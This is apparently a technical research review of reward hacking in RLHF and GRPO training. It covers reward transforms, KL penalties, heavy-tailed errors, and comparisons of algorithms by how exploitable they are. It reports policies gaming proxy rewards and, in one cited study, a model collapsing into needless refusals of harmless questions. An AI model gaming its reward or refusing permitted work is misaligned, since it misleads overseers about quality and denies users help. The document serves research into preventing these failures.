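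The method requires a judge to read every response and the larger model to run periodically. It also relies on the larger model's judgement of what makes a good response. The 20 counselling penalties include ones for explaining why a technique works, restating at length what the patient said, and reassuring the patient that an exercise will not be a burden. A psychologist might sometimes want a response to do any of these things. If the reward model learned to value such behaviour for good reasons, penalising it replaces the experts' judgement with a language model's.

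### Retraining the reward model

Researchers can also use a list of exploited habits to correct errors in the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues collected about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies in which one reply triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. They marked the reply without penalties as preferred in each pair, added the pairs to the 30,000 original training examples, and trained a new reward model.

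The policy exploited the new reward model too. Without penalties, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With this model, Dynalize found 15 habits, most of them different from the earlier ones. The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem, as the old model chose the preferred reply in 78.5 per cent of test pairs and the new one in 78.6 per cent.

The design of the new pairs may have contributed. Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred replies from the quarter that the old reward model scored highest, to make sure they were good. This could have strengthened any undeserved preference not yet on the list.

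Refitting the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes may work better than repairing it once. Ono and colleagues tested one such method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, on TL;DR summaries with Pythia 1B. Refitting after every 100,000 samples raised Dr. GRPO's final win rate from 21.0 to 57.6 per cent, close to SignCert-PO's 60.0 per cent. Combining refitting with SignCert-PO raised it to 62.3 per cent. Each result with refitting comes from a single run, and the gold model used to judge the results had also labelled the proxy's original training data.

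## Whether a rescaling can remove an exploit

The methods in the previous section all needed features, a second judge or a list of bad habits in addition to the scores. Developers could avoid that extra work if rescaling alone removed exploits. The argument that it cannot combines a simple fact about increasing functions, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used to derive the log-sigmoid, with a claim about GRPO's updates. That claim can be derived from the formulas for the advantage, but it is not a published theorem. The main reply is that developers train with a KL penalty and stop early, so they never reach the policy the argument is about.

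### The highest score stays highest

Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward always gives the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Rescaling the scores with an increasing function leaves the same response with the highest score, so the best policy doesn't change. In the example group, that policy produces the exploit whether the reward is the raw 8.0, the sigmoid's 1.00 or the top rank.

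A hard ceiling is a partial exception. If the ceiling is 2.0, the exploit ties with the two best honest responses, so training neither favours nor discourages it relative to them. A function that falls again at very high scores would remove the exploit, but it would also penalise a response that deserved its score of 8.0.

If the reward model makes only magnitude errors, it ranks every response to a prompt correctly, so the highest-scoring response is the best one and exaggerated gaps do no harm in the end. Some increasing function would turn the proxy rewards for that prompt into the gold rewards, although nobody could find it without knowing the gold rewards. No increasing function can correct an order error that puts a bad response on top, because increasing functions preserve the ranking.

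### Reinforcement until the exploit fills the group

Training might never reach that best policy, so the argument also has to cover the updates made during training. Suppose the exploit scores higher than anything else the policy writes, and k of the G responses in a group are copies of it. If the other responses all score Δ lower, each copy has the following advantage.

| Rule | Advantage of each exploit |
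|---|---|
| Mean-centred | Δ(G − k)/G |
| Group standardisation | √((G − k)/k) |
| Ranks (GOPO), averaged over the copies | 2(G − k)/(G − 1) |

Every entry is positive until k equals G. With group standardisation and eight responses, the advantage is 2.65 for a single exploit, 1.00 for each of four and 0.38 for each of seven. It reaches zero only when all eight are exploits, and by then the group contains no honest response to reinforce. If the other responses don't tie, the exploits' advantages change in size but remain positive, because the highest value in a group always exceeds the mean unless all the values are equal. A bounded transform changes Δ and so slows mean-centred training, but Δ does not appear in the other two rows.

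An exploit with a positive advantage does not necessarily spread immediately. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, the average update to that parameter is proportional to the response's probability times its average advantage. An honest response with a probability of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.4 therefore gets a larger update than an exploit with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 2.6 (0.12 against 0.026). The closest published result is the theorem of Li and colleagues that adding two rewards leads to the shortcut from any starting policy. In one of their calculations, the honest action gained ground at first and the shortcut took over later, so a run can improve for some time under a reward that eventually leads it to the exploit.

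The derivation also assumes that the policy produces the exploit at least sometimes. A run like those used to test GOPO, with 200 steps, 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt, samples about 205,000 responses. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response would probably not appear in such a run. Many exploits are easier to find because they develop gradually. For example, answers may become slightly longer or include one more list, with each small step earning a slightly higher score.

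### A cap from the KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the size of the reward affects the best policy as well as its order. As in the derivation of the log-sigmoid, the optimum for ordinary RLHF is

new probability = starting probability × exp(f(r)/β) / Z,

where f(r) is the transformed reward and Z is the average of exp(f(r)/β) over the starting policy's responses. If f(r) lies between 0 and 1, the exponential is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1. No response can therefore become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was at the start. Raw scores have no such limit.

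The table gives the final probability of an exploit that begins at one in a million. In the first three rows, all other responses earn the same reward. Under PAR, a response that ties with its reference earns 0.5, and no response can lead it by more than 0.5. The last row uses the reward from QRPO, which is the share of the starting model's responses that a new response matches or beats.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 |
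|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, lead of 3 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Bounded, lead of 1 | 2.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Bounded, lead of 0.5 | 0.015% | 21% | Over 99.9% |
| Quantile against the starting model | 0.001% | 0.0025% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the bounded reward keeps the exploit near 2 per cent of responses, while a raw lead of 3 takes it to nearly 100 per cent. This is a valid objection to the invariance argument, because the transform has changed the best policy to one whose responses are mostly honest. But the protection weakens quickly as β falls. With a lead of 1, the exploit stays below half of responses only if β is above about 0.072.

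Developers often use smaller values, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Fu and colleagues used 0.005 in their main comparison, which gives a cap of e²⁰⁰. That is far too large to have prevented the exploits that ruined the run with unshaped rewards, so PAR's success in that comparison must come from how training proceeded, not from this limit on the final policy.

The quantile reward does better because its cap grows only as 1/β.

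### How GRPO loosens the cap

All of these limits assume the ordinary RLHF objective. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation after any transform, and Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what this does when the reward is 0 or 1. He assumed that each round of training finds the exact optimum with a KL penalty. If p is the success rate in the previous round, the new odds of success are the starting odds multiplied by

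exp( 1 / (β√(p(1 − p))) ),

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, this factor is at least exp(2/β).

Mroueh presents the result as good news because it means that GRPO raises the success rate above its starting value. The same mathematics applies if the response that earns a reward of 1 is an exploit. At β = 0.1, bounding the reward lets the exploit's odds grow by a factor of at most 22,000, but standardising that bounded reward makes them grow by a factor of at least 485 million. An exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million then ends at 99.8 per cent or more.

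GRPO's KL penalty also does less than its name suggests to discourage responses that the reference model rarely writes. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) studied stationary policies, which GRPO's average update leaves unchanged. They found that although the penalty estimates the usual KL divergence, its gradient at such a policy is that of the reverse divergence, which swaps the two distributions. The usual divergence heavily penalises the policy for writing responses that the reference model almost never writes, whereas the reverse mainly penalises it for no longer writing responses that the reference model often writes.

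The effect on an exploit follows from setting the average update to zero. Each response must then satisfy

average advantage = β × (1 − starting probability / final probability).

For an exploit that was initially very rare, the right-hand side is close to β. In a large group where all other responses tie, mean-centring gives an exploit with final probability p an average advantage of (1 − p)Δ, so p = 1 − β/Δ. With a bounded reward, a lead of 1 and β = 0.1, the exploit reaches 90 per cent instead of the 2 per cent in the table. Group standardisation cancels the lead, so the average advantage is √((1 − p)/p) with or without the sigmoid, and p = 1/(1 + β²), which is 99 per cent for the same β.

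These figures come from derivations for an artificial case with only two reward levels. A transform can still change the outcome when honest responses have different scores, but not in a group of two. As Vojnovic and Yun point out, group standardisation then gives the higher-scoring response +1 and the other −1, whatever their scores.

They also describe how to restore the ordinary RLHF objective by dropping the division by the standard deviation and using a penalty with the same gradient as the usual KL divergence. A developer who bounds the reward to get the exp(1/β) cap needs both changes.

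### A sigmoid followed by standardisation

The honest responses in the example group have different scores, so a transform has some effect there. The next table shows the results of applying each transform with a reference score of 1.6 and then standardising within the group.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.65 | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.19 | −0.09 | +2.61 |
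| Sigmoid | −1.10 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.33 | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.44 | +2.31 |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.37 | −0.96 | −0.58 | −0.23 | +0.09 | +0.37 | +0.62 | +2.07 |

The sigmoid shrinks the exploit's lead, but it also shrinks the standard deviation from 2.15 to 0.19, so after dividing by the standard deviation, the exploit's advantage has fallen only from 2.61 to 2.31. The honest responses benefit more. The two best keep the positive advantages the sigmoid gave them, and the exploit's share of the group's squared advantages falls from 85 to 67 per cent.

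This could help explain why PAR had such a weak effect in Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs. According to their description of the algorithm, those runs divided the shaped rewards by the group's standard deviation. They also list a group size of five, and in a group of that size no advantage can exceed 2, with or without the sigmoid.

PAR also loses the stronger KL penalty it had in PPO, because GRPO adds its penalty separately, after dividing by the group's standard deviation has restored the advantages to their usual size. The absence of a critic could also explain the weak results. Running PAR with advantages that are mean-centred but not divided by the standard deviation would help distinguish between these explanations, provided the developer adjusted the learning rate for the smaller updates.

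### Heavy-tailed errors

Another argument for bounding concerns rare but very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They found that whether a KL penalty is enough to prevent exploitation depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

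Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise its average proxy reward by at least about 10 by increasing the chance of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 per cent, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of errors above 100,000 to one in 10,000 would gain at least as much, at a divergence of only 0.0024. By choosing ever larger and rarer errors, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while barely moving from the starting model, and its true reward need not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain of 10 would require a divergence of 50.

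A bounded reward cannot have heavy tails, so it rules out this failure. However, the bound has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues warn that if developers apply a sigmoid to the policy's average reward instead, the near-optimal policies are again no better than the starting model. They also warn that bounding can discard real differences in outcomes. For example, an agent that trades shares would learn to ignore the rare huge gains and losses that determine its profit.

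It is unclear whether preference reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. The distribution of scores for random token strings was harder to classify. They also used an automated search to find high-scoring strings, but these were so improbable that using them 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of more than 13 and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

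Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit. Since the reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, they suggest that the gold rewards measured by Gao, Schulman and Hilton fell because errors depended on quality. One of their examples shows how this can happen without heavy tails. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses within 1 of the average, where it adds noise with a variance of 4. Nearly all extremely high scores then belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so the average quality of the highest scorers stays below 1 however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give a limit of 0, but the normal distribution gives 1, the top of the noisy range.) A bounded transform keeps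 the responses in the same order, so the highest scorers would be the same.

### What the overoptimisation curves imply

The older experiments of Gao and colleagues provide evidence about order errors, because they also tested best-of-n sampling. This method draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the model is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed

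gold reward = d (a − b d),

which peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then checked it with a run up to 60,000.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so no increasing transform can change which response it picks. Gao and colleagues note that rescaling their proxy scores made no difference to it. If a proxy ranked all responses correctly, best-of-n would always choose the best one available, and a larger n could never reduce the gold reward. Where the gold reward falls as n grows, the proxy must therefore be misranking some of the highest-scoring responses. Rescaling could not have corrected those errors, at least in that setting.

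Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement-learning runs with different KL penalties. With a stronger penalty, the gold reward stopped changing earlier, but it was the same at any given distance from the starting policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a transform that only strengthens the penalty will keep a policy near its highest gold reward without raising that maximum. Fu and colleagues found something similar with PAR, which protected late checkpoints much more than it improved the best one.

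Methods that train directly on preference pairs have no separate scores to rescale, but their win rates also decline with overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and divergence but did not prevent the decline.

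The September 2026 study by Aouad and colleagues adds a limit that depends on the preference data. In their model the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the average gain in gold reward is at most

σ √( 2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) ),

where p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The limit applies to any policy that learns about quality only from those comparisons, so it holds however developers fit the reward model or transform its scores. If p is 1 per cent, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 4.2 standard deviations and 3 million allow 4.7. No rescaling can exceed the limit for the data already collected.

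The proof also gives some support to keeping only the order of the scores. To show that a policy can come within a constant factor of the limit, Aouad and colleagues construct one that ranks responses by the share of comparisons they won and picks the highest available, without using the size of the gaps between those shares. However, their model leaves out a major cause of exploitation. It treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so the responses share no feature, such as length or flattery, that the reward model could overrate across thousands of them.

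### The share of exploits that are order errors

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers measured whether exploits involve errors of order or of magnitude. They could take responses that training is reinforcing and pair each with a lower-scoring response to the same prompt. People or a strong independent judge would then choose the better one. If they prefer the lower-scoring response, the reward model has made an order error. If they prefer the higher-scoring response, but less often than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for such pairs, it has made a magnitude error.

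Bounded and rank transforms can correct much of the damage if most exploits are magnitude errors, where the top-scoring responses really are better but have too much influence. If most exploits are order errors, they can delay exploitation and protect honest responses in the meantime, but the reward model will still score the wrong responses higher.

Existing results give a rough answer. By the end of Fu and colleagues' unshaped PPO run, the policy won only 0.37 per cent of comparisons with the starting model (before any correction for answer length), although its proxy reward had kept rising. Nearly all of its responses must by then have been order errors relative to the starting model's, but training had ruined that policy. In their GRPO run on Llama3.1-8B without PAR, the share of losing responses grew from about 32 to 48 per cent while the proxy reward rose. Some of those losses could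 be the judge's mistakes or involve responses that the reward model also scored lower.

Their calibration test, in which predicted win probabilities above 0.8 stopped tracking actual wins, is harder to interpret. A response with a prediction of 0.95 may still be better than the reference, in which case the reward model has overestimated its chance of winning but ranked the two correctly. The test does not show whether that response is also better than one with a prediction of 0.85, a comparison that affects training once most of the policy's responses score that high. Ono and colleagues came closer to testing this when they compared pairs of the policy's own responses and found that agreement between the proxy and the gold model fell towards chance during training with mean-centred advantages.

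Measuring the share would be most useful early in a run, when an exploit is still rare and has just begun to receive positive advantages. Researchers should also weight each pair by the advantage of its higher-scoring response, so that the result reflects what the update reinforces. About 400 pairs would be enough to estimate an unweighted share to within 5 percentage points, and a weighted estimate would need somewhat more.

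## What the comparisons of algorithms show about robustness

A rescaling can make training harder to exploit even if it leaves the reward model's ordering errors in place, for example by letting responses that don't exploit those errors improve for longer before exploits become dominant. Only experiments can show whether it does. Several teams have trained the same model with different algorithms and had an outside judge grade the results, but most of these comparisons change several things at once, and most stop every run after the same amount of training.

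### A reward built to be exploited

The most direct test comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, on a mix of harmless questions about pictures, which it should answer, and risky ones, which it should refuse. To compare algorithms, they wrote a reward that does not depend on the picture, the question or the risk. The sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" scores 5 points, any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot" scores 1, and everything else scores −1. Responses longer than 15 words lose 0.5 points for every five extra words. A policy therefore maximises its reward by giving the 5-point refusal to every prompt.

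Yao and colleagues trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, with 500 prompts and eight responses per prompt. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the responses to 500 test prompts. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses that the judge labels as hacking. The judge was told to count needless refusals, generic answers and responses that look safe without doing the task, but not correct refusals. The worse rate (WR) is the share of prompts on which the judge scores the trained policy's response below the starting policy's. A high WR is therefore bad, although WR usually means win rate elsewhere.

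GRPO's hacking rate was between 48 and 53 per cent across the model sizes, while RLOO's was 67 to 68 per cent. DAPO's fell from 67.2 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 48.5 with 4 billion and 45.5 with 8 billion, the lowest of the three algorithms at that size. None of them was close to robust. GRPO made between 62 and 75 per cent of responses worse, and RLOO between 62 and 85. On harmless questions, RLOO made 86.1 per cent of the largest model's responses worse, compared with 73.9 per cent for DAPO. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable and advise against RLOO.

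With 500 test prompts, each hacking rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the gap between GRPO and RLOO. But the researchers report no repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the gap.

### Whether the division dilutes an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower hacking rate to its group normalisation, which they think "dilutes extreme reward signals". They argue that RLOO passes those signals on efficiently and so speeds up the collapse into a single template.

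Bay and Yearick prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update for a prompt equals a fixed direction, from the worse responses towards the better ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the number of responses in the group and k is the number of better ones. The same multiplier applies to any two reward levels, because the gap Δ between them cancels. For RLOO, the multiplier is Δ × k(G − k)/(G(G − 1)).

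Suppose one response in a group of eight is the template and the others are short ordinary answers, so that Δ is 6. The multiplier is then 0.75 for RLOO and 0.33 for GRPO. With four templates in the group, it is 1.71 for RLOO and 0.50 for GRPO. The explanation is right in these cases. But a policy may learn to refuse in other words before it finds the exact sentence, and such a refusal scores only 2 points more than an ordinary answer. If one response in eight is such a refusal, the multiplier is 0.25 for RLOO and 0.33 for GRPO, so the division strengthens this early step towards the template. The agents trained by Wang are an extreme case of the same effect, since a reward worth at most 1 per cent of the reward for success dominated their training after the division.

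Even where the division shrinks the update, it mainly slows training. Under the formula derived earlier for two reward levels, GRPO with the KL coefficient used here (0.04) stops reinforcing the template only when the template makes up about 99.8 per cent of responses. The formula assumes large groups, but it suggests that GRPO would eventually have collapsed as RLOO did. The training curves for the smallest model fit this, with RLOO reaching a high reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO.

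RLOO's nearly constant hacking rate may also reflect a ceiling. If a policy refuses every prompt, the judge should count only the needless refusals as hacking, so the rate cannot rise much above the share of harmless prompts. If about two thirds of the test prompts were harmless, RLOO had probably collapsed into refusing every prompt at every model size, and so had DAPO on the smallest model, while GRPO had collapsed only partly.

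DAPO's results are a further problem for the explanation, because DAPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. On the smallest model, its hacking rate was at least 14 points above GRPO's, which is nearly the whole gap between GRPO and RLOO, so something other than the division must be able to produce a gap of that size. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to decoupled clipping, which sets separate upper and lower limits on changes in a token's probability. However, the settings they list for DAPO are a single clip range of 0.2 and DAPO's loss, with everything else as in GRPO. That loss averages over all the tokens in a batch, whereas GRPO averages within each response first, so long responses count for more under DAPO. RLOO also differed from GRPO in more than the division, because it included the KL penalty in the reward. Running GRPO with mean-centred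 advantages and no other change would have isolated the effect of normalisation.

### The same algorithm with better rewards

In their other experiments, Yao and colleagues kept GRPO and changed the reward. The first reward gave the policy credit for answering or refusing according to the question's risk label, without checking the answer's content. With this reward, the hacking rate was 42.6 per cent for the 2-billion-parameter model and 18.3 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding credit for words shared with a reference answer reduced these rates to 25.5 and 11.9 per cent.

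Another reward term gave credit for naming things visible in the picture, which a program checked by matching keywords. It raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every model size, because a response can name objects without using them to answer the question. On questions about charts, a vision-language model checked the visual evidence instead, and the rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. Yao and colleagues attribute the fall to the more reliable checker, but the task had also changed.

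They also measured the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the hacking rate among test prompts where the training reward scores the trained policy's response above the starting policy's. In several settings it was higher than the overall hacking rate, so the gains in reward there were concentrated on exploits. The rate comes close to measuring the share of order errors, although a response can count as hacking and still be no worse than the one it replaced. All these rewards were hand-written rules, so the rates themselves may not carry over to preference models.

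### Rankings that change with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implemented 51 algorithms in one framework but compared only eight of them across model sizes, although Yao and colleagues cite it as a study in which the ranking of all 51 changed with size. The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the main measure was accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study did not measure reward-model exploitation or compare ways of normalising rewards.

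The ranking did change with model size. Among the main methods, SimPO, a simplified form of DPO that needs no reference model, had the lowest accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7 per cent) and the highest at 7 billion (85.8 per cent). But Li ran GRPO and its variants only on the two smallest models, so the reversal concerns methods that train on fixed data and does not directly support the finding that DAPO overtakes GRPO as models grow. Some of the differences also came from formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 per cent under a lenient reading of its answers and 10.7 per cent under the strict one used for the ranking.

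Li's results still help in judging other comparisons, because details of the loss unrelated to normalisation made a large difference within the GRPO family. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO with a token-level loss reached 58.0 per cent, while GSPO, a variant that works on whole responses, reached 39.6 per cent. GSPO's figure came from an earlier checkpoint, but the difference makes it more plausible that DAPO's loss affected its hacking rate.

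Li also found that runs with different random seeds had produced identical models, because the software shuffled the data in the same order every time. After the correction, two DPO runs on the 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5 and 12.4 per cent. A gap of 4 points between single runs could therefore be due to chance.

In a separate experiment with five seeds per method, none of the other DPO variants was significantly better than DPO. The best of them, ORPO, led by 4.1 points, but this was not significant after correction for 19 comparisons. Five seeds were too few to rule out a useful improvement, so the result is only limited evidence that the methods perform equally well. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* also compared such methods in a single framework, with the same tuning parameter for each, because their developers usually test them with different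 training recipes.

### Standardised against mean-centred advantages

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests division by the group's standard deviation more cleanly, with a preference reward model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO, with and without the division, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent, and the result on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent. With two rewards that combined quality and diversity, removing it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points. The creative-writing result improved with one of these rewards and fell by 0.9 points with the other.

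The researchers attribute the improvement to noise in the reward model's scores. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 on every prompt. If the true quality of the responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, differences in quality account for 96 per cent of the variance in their scores. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure is 20 per cent. After the division, both prompts contribute advantages of the same overall size, so the second adds much more noise to the update. They found that the division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong marks.

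These results point in the opposite direction to the dilution argument, because an outside judge rated the policies trained without the division as better. But the results include only each policy's judged quality, not its proxy reward or its KL divergence from the starting model, so the improvement could come from less exploitation or from faster learning. In Weng and colleagues' diagnostic, for instance, the version without the division learned faster.

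*AlphaBet* (2026) evaluates every saved checkpoint from runs that trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open language model, to forecast events with and without the division. Each run used one of two scoring rules that reward truthful probabilities. Whichever rule was used in training, the division made the forecasts progressively worse on both, while the accuracy of the top prediction stayed about the same. The damage was mainly to reliability, which measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The forecasts still separated likely events from unlikely ones, but the probabilities were too extreme. This supports Bereket and Leskovec's earlier finding that the division causes overconfidence, although no preference model was involved.

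Hu and colleagues also blame the group's standard deviation. In one experiment, they trained on only 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition and tested on problems from the 2025 competition. On the first attempt, GRPO solved 95.0 per cent of the training problems and none of the test problems, while REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch, solved 71.0 per cent and 2.5 per cent. With 16 attempts per problem, GRPO solved 0.4 per cent of the test problems and REINFORCE++ solved 40.0 per cent.

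GRPO had memorised the training problems, which is a different failure from exploiting a reward model's errors. It reached its high training score within a few steps, while REINFORCE++ was still far from that level at the end of training. Testing GRPO when it had solved 71 per cent of the training problems would show whether REINFORCE++ generalises better or just memorises more slowly.

### Normalisation in direct preference methods

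Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, blame missing normalisation for overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods, but they use the word in a different sense. DPO treats the policy itself as an implicit reward model, in which a response's reward is

r = β log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model) + β log Z,

where Z depends only on the prompt. DPO trains on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The loss can therefore improve while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

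Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Annotators prefer B to A and never see C. After training, the probabilities might be 0.175 for A, 0.525 for B and 0.3 for C, or they might be 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. B is three times as likely as A in both cases, so DPO's loss is the same, but the second policy usually gives C, which nobody has evaluated.

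Im and colleagues add a penalty that discourages this:

λ × [log((p_chosen + p_rejected) / (reference p_chosen + reference p_rejected))]².

Each p is an average probability per token, calculated by raising the response's probability to the power of one over its length. The penalty is zero when the pair's total is the same as under the reference model. The resulting methods are called N-DPO and N-SimPO. Because of the length adjustment, the penalty controls the responses' actual probabilities only loosely. If the average token probabilities of two 200-token responses change from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.5, the total stays at 1.3, but the first response becomes about 400 billion times as likely.

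GRPO does almost the reverse. Subtracting the group mean discards any offset shared by all responses to a prompt, whereas N-DPO's penalty is meant to control such an offset. N-DPO also does not rescale a reward model's scores or sample a group from the current policy.

Im and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. N-DPO had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for all three. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 21.7 per cent with DPO and 25.0 with N-DPO, a relative gain of 15 per cent (the paper says over 20). DPO lowered that model's average score on general knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.3 points, while N-DPO raised it by 3.0. N-SimPO's results were mixed. It raised the win rate of the weakest model, OLMo-7B-SFT, from 5.2 to 8.7 per cent, but left its average on the general tests 4.8 points below the starting model's,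 compared with 0.7 for SimPO. On the other two models, N-SimPO's win rates were slightly lower than SimPO's.

DPO can improve responses even as it makes the preferred ones less likely, perhaps because a few tokens account for much of the drop in likelihood. In an analysis of individual tokens, most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop in a response was typically around 10. N-DPO mainly reduced those extreme changes.

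The results support the penalty for DPO, but Im and colleagues state that their analysis and penalty do not generalise to online settings, in which the policy learns from its own new responses. GRPO is an online method, so their experiments are not evidence for or against dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

### What each comparison holds equal

The table describes the designs of the main comparisons. The seeds column has an entry only where the number of training runs is known.

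| Study | Algorithm | Transforms compared | What judged quality | Seeds | Matched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GRPO, DAPO, RLOO | Group standardisation, leave-one-out | Vision-language model | – | Steps |
| Fu and colleagues | PPO, A2C, GRPO | Raw, clipped, scaled and bounded rewards | Language-model judge | – | Steps; one comparison at similar proxy reward |
| Choi and colleagues | GRPO, GOPO | Group standardisation, ranks | GPT-5 | – | Steps; also proxy reward |
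| *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* | GRPO | Group standardisation, mean-centring | GPT-4o | – | Neither proxy reward nor KL |
| Weng and colleagues | GRPO | Group standardisation, mean-centring | Programmatic instruction checks | 1 | Steps |
| *AlphaBet* | GRPO | Group standardisation, mean-centring | Outcomes of events | – | Steps, at every checkpoint |
| Hu and colleagues (chat) | GRPO, RLOO, ReMax, REINFORCE++ | Group, leave-one-out and batch normalisation | Chat benchmark | – | Neither proxy reward nor KL |
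| Liu and colleagues (tool use) | GRPO, GDPO | Sum with or without division; separate standardisation | Tool-use benchmark | 5 | Neither proxy reward nor KL |
| Ono and colleagues | Dr. GRPO, SignCert-PO | Mean-centring, adjustment for uncertain signs | Gold reward model | 3 in the main settings | Final checkpoints; peaks in one setting |

The seeds used by Ono and colleagues cover more than the usual random variation. In their main settings, each seed had its own fine-tuned starting model, preference data, reward model and policy. This matters for exploitation because reward models trained on different samples of comparisons may have different errors to exploit.

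No study in the table compares its transforms at equal KL divergence. Most compare policies after the same amount of training, which can make a slow algorithm look robust. Suppose two algorithms follow the same path at different speeds, and the gold reward depends only on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With a = 2 and b = 1, the formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton gives a gold reward of d(2 − log d), which peaks at d = 2.7. The fast algorithm increases d by 2 every 1,000 steps, and the slow one increases it by 1.

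The fast and slow algorithms are equally exploitable, but which one looks better depends on when they are compared. After 1,000 steps, the fast algorithm has a gold reward of 2.6 and the slow one 2.0. After 3,000 steps, the fast algorithm has fallen to 1.2 and the slow one has risen to 2.7, so the slow algorithm looks resistant to exploitation. A developer could match the slow algorithm's result by stopping the fast one halfway.

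Comparing policies with the same proxy reward, as in the GOPO experiments, is more informative. The comparison must use the original, untransformed reward for both policies, because a score of 0.9 after a sigmoid means something different from a raw 0.9. It should also exclude policies that have broken down, because their proxy reward can pass through the same value while falling as it did while rising.

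Comparing algorithms at equal KL divergence from the starting model tests how much quality each gains for the same amount of change. This comparison is less reliable when response lengths differ, because the divergence of a response is summed over its tokens. A policy that writes longer answers can have a higher total even if its divergence per token is the same. Researchers should therefore compare the algorithms both ways and report average response length.

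### An experiment to separate speed from robustness

A suitable experiment would change only the rule for turning scores into advantages, keeping the starting policy, reward model, prompts, group size, loss and KL penalty fixed. It should compare group standardisation, mean-centring, subtracting the group mean and dividing by a batch-level spread, and ranking. In groups of eight, the ranks should be scaled to a range of ±1.53, which puts GOPO on the same scale as standardisation. Applying a sigmoid to the scores and then mean-centring them would test the effect of bounding the scores without dividing by the group's spread, which partly undoes the bounding.

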